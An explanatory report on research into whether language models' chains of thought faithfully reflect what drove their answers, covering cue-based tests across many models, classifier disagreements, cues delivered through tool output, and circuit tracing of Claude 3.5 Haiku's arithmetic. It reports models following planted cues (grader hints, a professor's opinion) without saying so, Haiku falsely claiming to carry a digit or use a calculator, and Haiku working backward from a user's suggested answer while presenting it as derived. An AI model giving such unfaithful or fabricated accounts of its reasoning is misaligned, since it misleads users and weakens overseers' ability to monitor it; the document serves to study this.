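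In general, let C be the number of answers that move to the cued option, O the number that move to any other new option, M the number of explanations that acknowledge the cue, and n the number of options per question. Then

corrected rate = M / (C − O/(n − 2)),

with anything above 100% counted as 100%.

The formula assumes that, when an answer changes, the model acknowledges the cue only if the cue caused the change. But the cue is in the prompt on every run, and a model may mention it even when it made no difference. If the model mentioned the cue in all 5 of the example's chance changes, it did so in only 7 of the 35 real ones, and the true rate is 20%.

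It also assumes that random changes of answer are spread evenly over the options. This is doubtful when a model is likely to choose either of two options, and especially when the cue is correct. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong about tests of thirty models, notes that a model is given a correct cue only on questions it got wrong without one, and that it sometimes gets such questions right when asked again. These changes would go to the cued option more often than an even spread predicts.

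Repeating the question without the cue gives a more direct estimate. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of correction. A monitor reads each chain of thought and flags it if it attributes the result to the intervention. The score for a question is the share of successful runs that the monitor flags, divided by the share of successful runs that the intervention must have caused, capped at 1. The paper averages scores only over questions where the intervention raised the success rate.

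Another difficulty is that a model can raise its acknowledgment rate by following fewer cues, because the rate covers only answers that the cue changed. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves an extreme case. A second model checks whether an explanation credits the cue. If it doesn't, the system removes the cue and asks the question again, which brings back the original answer. That answer no longer counts as changed, so it drops out of the calculation. If the second model makes no mistakes and the first always gives the same response to the same prompt, all the remaining changed answers have explanations that credit the cue, and the rate is 100%. The user benefits, since an unacknowledged cue no longer affects the answer, but the model hasn't become any better at reporting what influenced it. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret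 without knowing how often the cue changed the answer.

### Twelve open-weight models

Anthropic's study left open whether reasoning models typically mention cues at such low rates. Young tested the six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, the largest with 685 billion parameters. He used 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA, and for each question he picked one wrong option at random as the target of all six cues. Every model answered every question once without a cue and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs.

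The five kinds of cue that consist of added text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those in which they appeared. Young left the visual pattern out of the main analysis, partly because it changed only 186 answers. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each chain of thought treated the cue as a reason for the answer.

By this measure, the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the changed answers. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across kinds of cue, it ranged from 35.5% for consistency to 79.4% for unethical information. Young had expected models to mention subtle cues, such as metadata, least often, but the lowest rates were for the two cues that apply social pressure, a professor's opinion and the model's own earlier answer. He suggests that training teaches models to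 point out rule-breaking, and that admitting deference conflicts with training to reason independently, but he did not test either idea.

Cues that change more answers count for more in the overall rate. The unethical cue, which had the highest rate, supplied 3,232 of the 10,276 cases. The unweighted average across the five kinds of cue would be about 63%.

Young found almost no linear relationship between a model's size and its acknowledgment rate, and he concludes that training matters more than size. This conclusion is less well supported than the finding, because he did not vary the training of any model and the comparison included only one model from most families. The newer DeepSeek model had a higher acknowledgment rate than DeepSeek-R1 (89.9% against 74.8%), which fits his view, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways. The two OLMo models, from the research institute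 AI2, went through the same two types of training, and the one with 32 billion weights had a rate of 81.0%, against 56.9% for the one with 7 billion.

Three studies report quite different rates at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges a cue's influence. Anthropic reported 39% and Young 74.8%, while Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the model described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time. Young suggests that his figure differs from Anthropic's because the version he reached through an online service may have changed since Anthropic's tests, his judge applied a broader standard, and his cues were more explicit. His version of the unethical cue, for instance, told the model to use the information, and a model is probably more likely to mention an instruction than a stray tag.

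#### Thinking text and final answer

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought (its "thinking") and a final answer for the user. Young searched both for keywords linked to the cue, such as "professor" or "grader". On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts and about 28.6% of the final answers. The table gives the figures for eight of the models.

| Model | Thinking text contains a keyword | Final answer contains a keyword |
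| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Young's results don't establish his claim that the models recognise the influence of the cue and "systematically suppress" it in their answers. His prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a letter with a line of justification will rarely contain any of the keywords, whatever the thinking text contained. The comparison would be fairer if each model had also had to explain its choice to the user. The gap between the thinking text and the answer still matters in practice, because a person who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the cue. The 87.5% figure is not an acknowledgment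 rate, because the keyword search also counts thinking text that mentions the professor only to dismiss the professor's opinion.

### What counts as acknowledging a cue

In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods of classification to the same 10,276 chains of thought:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment in 74.4%.
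- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the texts that matched no pattern, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the cue was a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The choice of classifier alone can therefore change the overall rate by up to 12.9 points. The largest difference for a single model was 30.6 points, for Qwen3.5-27B, which ranked first of the 12 by the combined method and seventh by Claude's judgment. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rate also depends on the kind of cue.

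| Kind of cue | Changed answers | Patterns plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For sycophancy, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of the chains of thought. The combined method found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of them and Claude in 53.9%, and two classifiers with those rates would agree on about 53.7% by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.06. In 883 cases only the combined method found an acknowledgment, and in 2 cases only Claude did.

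Young traces the gap to a common type of text, in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the question and reports that it "also" arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgment because the text mentions the professor. Claude doesn't, because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Young considers both readings defensible.

Claude's reading seems better for judging an explanation. The experiment has shown that the model answers differently without the professor's opinion, so an explanation that mentions the professor but presents the answer as independent misdescribes the professor's role. A mention may be enough for someone monitoring a model for outside influence, though, because it draws attention to the cue.

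Claude's judgments can't be treated as ground truth either, because Young had no human labels to check them against. Claude sometimes counted quite vague phrases as mentions of the cue. For example, it accepted a remark that an answer fitted "the expected format" as a reference to the metadata. Young's figures for the pattern search are also inconsistent. The average over the models is 74.4%, but the rates he lists for each kind of cue average about 82%. This inconsistency doesn't affect the difference between the other two methods.

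### Newer models and other places for a cue

Some of the latest commercial models are said to resist such cues, and the test can't measure anything in a model that never follows one. But researchers still find changed answers. In the LessWrong post on hint-based evaluations, all thirty models acknowledged incorrect cues more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 points. A cue counted as acknowledged only if the explanation both mentioned and used it. When a mention was enough, the median gap was about 21 points. The result is based partly on summaries of the models' reasoning, which may leave things out. Young cites a similar but much larger difference found by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful cues and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

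A model may be less likely to mention a correct cue because it can find sound reasoning that leads to the cued answer, and that reasoning appears sufficient without the cue. No sound reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so the model is more likely to mention the cue. If this is right, tests that cue wrong answers may overstate how often models acknowledge help in ordinary use, where the information they receive is mostly correct.

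Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, changed where the cue comes from. Models increasingly work as agents that use software tools to search files, mail and the web, so a cue can reach them through a tool's output. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, including large 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They wrote questions without an agreed answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added information about the user's preferences to either the user's message or a tool's output. The information was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to work them out.

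They also applied a stricter standard, which counts an explanation only if it states a decision to adapt the answer to the user. Noting the user's views and then arguing for the same side is not enough. All 15 models stated this decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when it was a plain summary than raw material. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models in the system prompt that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points for any model.

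These rates may include accidental matches. The researchers ran each two-sided question with a cue for each side, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Overall, the answers matched the cue between 43% and 58% of the time in each condition. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only questions on which the model had not committed to a side without a cue, but they still couldn't tell which answers the cue changed. If tool output influences a model less than the user's own message does, more of the matches after tool output will be accidental, and the explanations of those answers will rightly not mention a decision to follow the user. This could account for part of the difference between message and tool.

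### False, or only incomplete?

All of these tests count an explanation as a failure if it omits a cue that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such an explanation may only be incomplete, and still correct in what it does contain. A model's computation is spread over a very large number of operations, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava do agree that some chains of thought are unfaithful. Their title is a reply to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which warns against reading a chain of thought as an account of how a model works and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did so.

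They first repeated the usual test on three small models and three sets of common-sense and science questions. For every combination of model, question set and cue, at least 80% of the changed answers came with a chain of thought that didn't name the cue. They then offered three kinds of evidence that many of these chains of thought were not simply false.

#### Does the model use the text?

Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on chains of thought that didn't mention the cue. In the first, they replaced the chain of thought with dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. In the second, they trained the model to forget single steps of the reasoning and looked for the same effect. Some chains of thought that had failed the cue test passed these tests, up to 60% of them in one setting with the dots and more than half in many settings with the forgetting method.

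This shows that the models used the text, but not that the text describes what produced the answer. A model could write a poor argument for the cued option only because of the cue, then rely on that argument when it picks the option. Such a text would have causal faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness, a distinction made by Siegel, Camburu and colleagues.

#### Would another attempt have named the cue?

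If a model leaves out the cue only because it has limited room, then some of its other attempts should include it. Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer every question 128 times. They define *faithful@k* as the chance that at least one of k attempts names the cue. If n attempts follow the cue and c of those name it, then

faithful@k = 1 − (number of ways to pick k attempts from the n − c silent ones) / (number of ways to pick k from all n),

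averaged over the questions. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata, or with black squares that marked the answer, more attempts made little difference.

The score of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that names the cue in only 13% of its attempts on each question has about a 0.9 chance of naming it at least once in 16 attempts. A user normally reads only one attempt, which would omit the cue about seven times out of eight.

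Zaman and Srivastava also argue that the steady rise with k fits incomplete reporting better than occasional, random faithfulness, but the formula guarantees such a rise whenever some attempts name the cue and others don't, whatever the reason. They add that random faithfulness should produce similar growth for every kind of cue, but growth would also look flat for a cue that is mentioned very rarely. A cue named in one attempt in a thousand reaches only 0.016 at k = 16.

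The language model used to detect whether a text named the cue was also often wrong. By the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the texts it flagged named the cue, and it flagged only 31% of the texts that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and with forgetting on texts that contain none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held. That check doesn't cover faithful@k, where one false detection among k attempts counts as a success.

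#### Does the cue work through the reasoning?

The third kind of evidence is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of the cue's effect passes through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't name the cue. Let x be the question, x′ the question with the cue, r the reasoning written for x, and r′ the reasoning written for x′. Let p(x, r) be the probability of the cued answer when the model sees question x and reasoning r. Then, averaged over questions:

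- the direct effect is p(x′, r) − p(x, r), in which the cue is present but the reasoning is the old one;
- the indirect effect is p(x, r′) − p(x, r), in which the cue is gone but the reasoning written under its influence remains.

In an invented example, a model gives the cued answer a probability of 10% when the prompt has no cue. Adding the cue but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 35%, a direct effect of 25 points. Removing the cue but using the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. That reasoning contains no mention of the cue, yet it makes the cued answer more likely even when the cue isn't in the prompt.

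When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata, and generally smaller for the black squares. Larger models gave more mixed results. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of metadata was negative, meaning that the reasoning it wrote under the cue's influence made the cued answer less likely.

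On the opposite side of the dispute, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) lists completeness among the requirements for a faithful chain of thought, which must capture all the information in the prompt that matters for the answer. On this account, an omitted cue shows that information reached the answer without passing through the reasoning. But Zaman and Srivastava's results show that a cue can steer the reasoning without appearing in it.

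*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning*, an online post, argues that hidden information can influence the choices a model makes as it reasons, and that the resulting reasoning still sounds plausible and is hard to catch by looking for logical errors. *Thought Branches* (2025) studies this by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning, to see which sentences the cue encouraged and how much each one shifts the final answers. A cue might cause one obvious error or add a slight bias at every step that is hard to notice.

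Whether an explanation that omits the cue is false depends on what it claims. If it only lists considerations that did influence the answer, it can fairly be called incomplete. But an explanation also suggests that the reasons given were enough for the model to reach its answer. In the cancer question, a reader would infer that the case for fish persuaded the model. Without the cue, the same model chose a different answer, so what it knew about fish was not enough. An explanation that presents its reasons as sufficient is therefore wrong, even if every sentence about diet is true. If it says the model "also" arrived at the professor's answer, it explicitly makes the false claim that the model reached that answer independently.

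How much an unmentioned cue matters depends on what the explanation is used for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that most safety work doesn't require perfect faithfulness. It suggests treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for difficult tasks than as a model's account of itself. A model may have to write down the steps of a long plan, and a monitor can read them. But a model can use a cue that gives away the answer without writing out any steps, so a monitor that depends on the written text could miss it. The text could also fail to show a loan applicant why a bank's model turned them down, because one word in the application could change the decision without any written plan.

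To find out whether a model that omits a cue still drew on it, some researchers have started to look at the activations.

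## How Claude added 36 and 59, and how it said it did

Planting a cue can show that an explanation leaves out something in the prompt, but it helps less when the explanation describes steps inside the model. If a model adds two numbers and explains that it carried a 1, no word in the prompt corresponds to the carrying, so a researcher has nothing to remove.

In March 2025 Anthropic published *circuit tracing*, a method for following such steps through a model's activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic had released the previous October. In one case, the researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59 to get 95, and also asked it how it had done so.

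### How circuit tracing works

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains simple units called *neurons*, which process the information at each token. Neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues get around this by training a second network to reproduce what the neurons do, with a penalty for using many of its units at once. They call these units *features*. Each is a pattern in the activations, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They label a feature mainly by looking at the texts on which it is active.

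Replacing the neurons with the features gives a *replacement model*. Haiku's had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. It reproduced the neurons' output imperfectly, with a normalised error of about 22%. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

The researchers therefore correct the replacement model before tracing a particular prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features don't reproduce at each layer and token. They also record the original model's attention patterns, which are how much each token drew on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may get there by different steps.

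The next stage is the *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. If feature s has activation a and connects to feature t with weight w, the edge from s to t is a × w. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented example, a feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from one source and 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 from another. Its total input is 1.4, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

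Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change the activity of some features in Haiku and check whether the effects match the graph. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph had "Texas" features between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". The researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

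### Two routes to 95

To label the addition features, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. The labels are unusually complete because the plots cover every such sum.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel routes. One works with rough sizes. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. The other works with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a "lookup" feature for that combination, which feeds into one for a sum ending in 5. The graph also has a route of intermediate precision.

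The model needs both main routes to get the answer. The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92 is 95. In general, if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the closest number with the right last digit is the correct answer. The model doesn't need to carry, because the estimate uses the approximate size of both full numbers and so already includes what a carry would add.

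Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs a lookup step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose that a feature reads the two numbers directly, and write f(a, b) for its total on a + b. Each number makes its own contribution, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

since both sides contain the same contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. A feature that detected a sum of 5 in this way would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model first needs features for particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9.

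The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45. They also found it active in academic citations. Given a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

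The researchers tested both cases by changing the features in the original model.

| Prompt | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 + 59 | Suppress the features for a number ending in 6 | The answer becomes 98 |
| 36 + 59 | Suppress the features for a number ending in 9 | The answer becomes 91 |
| 36 + 59 | Suppress the rough-size features for the two numbers | The estimate features weaken, and the last-digit route is unaffected |
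| 36 + 59 | Suppress the lookup features for 6 and 9 | The answers spread over a range of 5 |
| *Polymer* citation | Replace the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9 | The predicted year changes from 1995 to 1998 |

The change to 1998 is the clearest result, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The change to 98 fits the same pattern, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By that reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

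Part of the agreement between the intervention results and the graph is automatic, because the intervention holds the changed values fixed up to a chosen layer. Features before that layer must respond as the graph predicts, even if the original model would have responded differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### "Carried the 1"

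In a separate conversation, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". Asked to explain briefly how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1, then added the tens (3+5+1=9)". This is a post hoc explanation, unlike the written cosine calculation that they also traced. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same set of features as for the bare sum, so the conversational prompt had not made the model switch to the carrying method.

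The first step in the explanation is close to what the graph shows. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, but the graph doesn't show a column of ones. The claim about carrying is different, because carrying would make the tens depend on the result for the ones. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 or 9, the last-digit route collapsed, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. If that estimate had depended on a carried 1, it should have dropped. The answers 98 and 1998 don't settle this, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1.

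If Claude had used the school method, losing the ones column would have left at least ten possible answers, from 90 to 99. Suppressing the lookup features left a range of only about 5, which is some further evidence that Claude made a separate, fairly accurate estimate of the total rather than calculating the tens digit.

The evidence against the carry is good but not conclusive, because the researchers held attention patterns fixed both in the graph and during the interventions. A carry that worked by redirecting attention would not have shown up in either.

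Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has no "metacognitive" insight into how it adds. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says more cautiously that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies. Both claims go beyond the experiment, because the researchers traced the graph from the answer, "95", not from the sentence explaining it. Comparing that graph with the explanation can show that the explanation is wrong, but not whether the model drew on the features that produced 95 when it wrote the explanation. Testing that would require tracing a graph from the word "carried", or changing the addition features as the model writes the explanation, with controls to rule out effects that come simply from disrupting the model.

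Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises in training. They think a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add without being shown a method, as training adjusts its weights until its answers are right. This is plausible, since textbooks often teach carrying the 1 and few people would describe combining an estimate near 92 with a final 5. It remains a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't vary the training data.

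#### A report or a justification?

Whether the explanation is unfaithful also depends on whether it is a report or a justification. If "I carried the 1" is a report of how Haiku added the numbers, it is probably false. It could also be a justification, meant to show the user why 95 is correct. People often ask "how did you get that?" because they want working they can check, and Haiku's working is sound. As a justification, the statement would not describe Haiku's computation, so it could not be unfaithful.

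The wording favours the first reading. The question was how the model got the answer, and the model replied in the first person and past tense, so a user has no reason to think it meant "here is a way to get 95". The second reading would also make the explanation useless as information about the model, which is what researchers and many users want from it.

The choice matters more for predicting where the model will go wrong than for checking the sum. Taken as a report, the explanation suggests that the model will make mistakes on sums that need a carry. The graph suggests that mistakes will occur when the model's estimate is too far off, whether or not there is a carry.

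People who explain something well are usually also good at doing it. In the philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that it is unsafe to infer the same of language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. In reply to the objection that brains also do many things at once, they say that in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough for the inference to work in practice. Haiku can explain school addition and can add, but its explanation is poor evidence of how it adds.

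### What circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and describe their examples as a biased sample that shows certain mechanisms exist. They report one reply about one sum, which is enough to show that a model can misdescribe its own addition but not how often this happens. Anthropic says that understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

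Attention is the largest gap. The graph includes the information that moves from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the method misses an important step for this reason. When Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" seem to work largely by changing where attention goes, which the method cannot detect. They call the case a kind of counterexample to their analysis.

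Another reason for doubt is that the replacement model doesn't fully match the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short chains of influence are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

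Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, later reviewed attempts to repeat the method on open models. These attempts reproduced many of the original findings, but error nodes often blocked the important paths. The group also points out that a graph traces a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues had partly dealt with this for addition by examining the connections between features across all 10,000 sums, and found a more general version of the same structure.

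A good check is to try the method on a mechanism that researchers already understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with GPT-2 Small, an old model, and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that make years later than the starting year more likely and earlier ones less likely. Goodfire found features that respond to larger numbers, but some promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and one was active only when the starting year ended in a number from 06 to 14. The method found relevant parts of the computation but divided it up differently from the earlier research.

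### Arithmetic in other models

Other researchers have found similar methods of addition in Meta's Llama models. The earlier *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in Llama 3 8B as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each push towards some answers. About 1% of the neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of addition features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as in Haiku, found by tracing neurons directly. This makes it less likely that the features in Haiku's graph are just a product of the replacement model.

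Llama also uses these mechanisms for more than bare sums. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), three Llama models use a shared circuit for sums written in symbols, in computer code and in word problems. Keeping only this circuit preserved the models' ability to do arithmetic, and removing it damaged that ability.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It studied Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours. Most of layer 18's contribution to the answers came from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

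The 28 neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster tracks the sum on a repeating scale, like a clock hand. On a scale of 10, the hand is in the same place for 4, 14 and 24, so it gives the last digit. On a scale of 2, it shows whether the sum is odd or even. The neurons use scales of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the positions on all of them together identify the answer. The scale of 100 could in principle distinguish all the sums below 100 by itself, but the shorter scales make the answer more precise. When the researchers switched off the two odd-even neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

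The model reuses this mechanism for questions that don't mention a sum. Asked which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this with activation patching: when they copied activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied activations from the August question into a sum, it output 14 or sometimes 114. Across the month questions copied into sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month.

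Given these results, if the model said it had counted forward through six months, its explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Saying that August is month 8 and that it had added 6 to get 14 would be roughly right, although Feucht and colleagues didn't establish how the model converts 14 to February. They caution that the mechanism may not generalise beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a mechanism in Llama 3 8B that sounds closer to the school method. Almost two-thirds of the neurons in the relevant layers were specific to one digit position in the result. But separate groups for ones and tens could work in parallel, as the routes in Haiku do, whereas the school method also requires the ones group to pass a carry to the tens group.

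### Is the label right?

The accounts of Haiku and Llama describe addition in different terms, perhaps partly because the researchers used different tools. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation, much like the clock hands Feucht and colleagues describe. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that circuit tracing breaks such shapes into many separate "lookup table" features. So "lookup" might describe how the replacement model divides up the computation, while "rotation" might better describe what the original model does. Neither description includes a carried 1, so the verdict on Haiku's explanation is the same either way.

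An intervention can show that an internal state affects a model's choices without showing that the state is a belief. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, about a tool from Anthropic that describes a model's activations in English. In one experiment, the researchers who tested the tool changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded" and changed the activations to match. The model's outputs changed, which they took as evidence that the description had revealed the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld object that the outputs would have changed in the same way if the state represented the task's instructions, or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

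They rate the Dallas experiment more highly because the label "Texas" led to a specific prediction that could have failed. Their one reservation is that the altered features belong to the replacement model, even though the effect appears in the original.

In the citation experiment, swapping the feature changed the output from 1995 to 1998. This supports the label "adds a 6 and a 9", but the same change would also occur if the original feature only promoted a final 5 and the new one a final 8. The plots are evidence against that explanation because they link the feature to 6 and 9, though other pairs, such as 7 and 8, also give a final 5. The label therefore depends on both the plots and the intervention, and the evidence for it would be weaker in a domain where researchers can't run every possible input.

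A label can also name something that the activations contain but the model doesn't use. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small models to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For N = 255 and B = 16, the digit at position 1 is 15. The obvious method is to divide N by B to the power D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The models were right on 99.83% of new combinations of N and B.

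The researchers then used *linear probes*, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from the activations. The probes recovered the result of the division from the activations at the token for D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This could suggest that the model computes the value there and passes it on to the answer.

To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what those positions read from it in another run. If the route carried the result of the division, swapping in a run with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other run differed only in D, the answer switched to that run's answer 99.84% of the time. The route carried the digit's position, and the value that the probes had found at that token didn't reach the answer through it.

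This is a small model trained on one task. The patching covered only one route, although a search for other routes found mostly separate paths for N, B and D that met near the output. The warning still applies to Haiku's explanation, which could be unfaithful even if a probe found a value in Haiku's activations that matched the carried 1. A researcher would have to change that value and see whether the tens digit of the answer also changed.

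## Three written solutions traced inside the model

Haiku explained its addition only after giving the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought, which Haiku wrote while still working on short maths problems. One problem required the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. The other two required cos(23423), which Haiku can't work out directly. In one of these two, the user suggested an answer.

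For the square root, the graph contains features for the step Haiku wrote down, taking the square root of 64. The written working is faithful on that step.

When asked for the cosine with no suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. The graph isn't needed to show that this is false, because Haiku had no access to a calculator. Lindsey and colleagues used the graph to look for where Haiku's number came from. They found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making up an answer without regard for the truth. The graph supports the claim that Haiku made up its answer, but it doesn't show whether Haiku had any regard for the truth.

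In the remaining problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's written solution gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, which appears to confirm the user's answer. The graph shows that Haiku had worked in the opposite order, dividing the user's answer by 5 and presenting the result as the cosine. Features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 lead to features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which lead to features for writing an 8. The 5 came partly from the question and partly from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which Haiku had already written.

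If 23423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. Someone who checked that step with a calculator might well have accepted it, although the working gives the wrong source for the number. Five times the true cosine is about 3.8, and Anthropic describes the hint of 4 as incorrect.

### Two checks on the backward working

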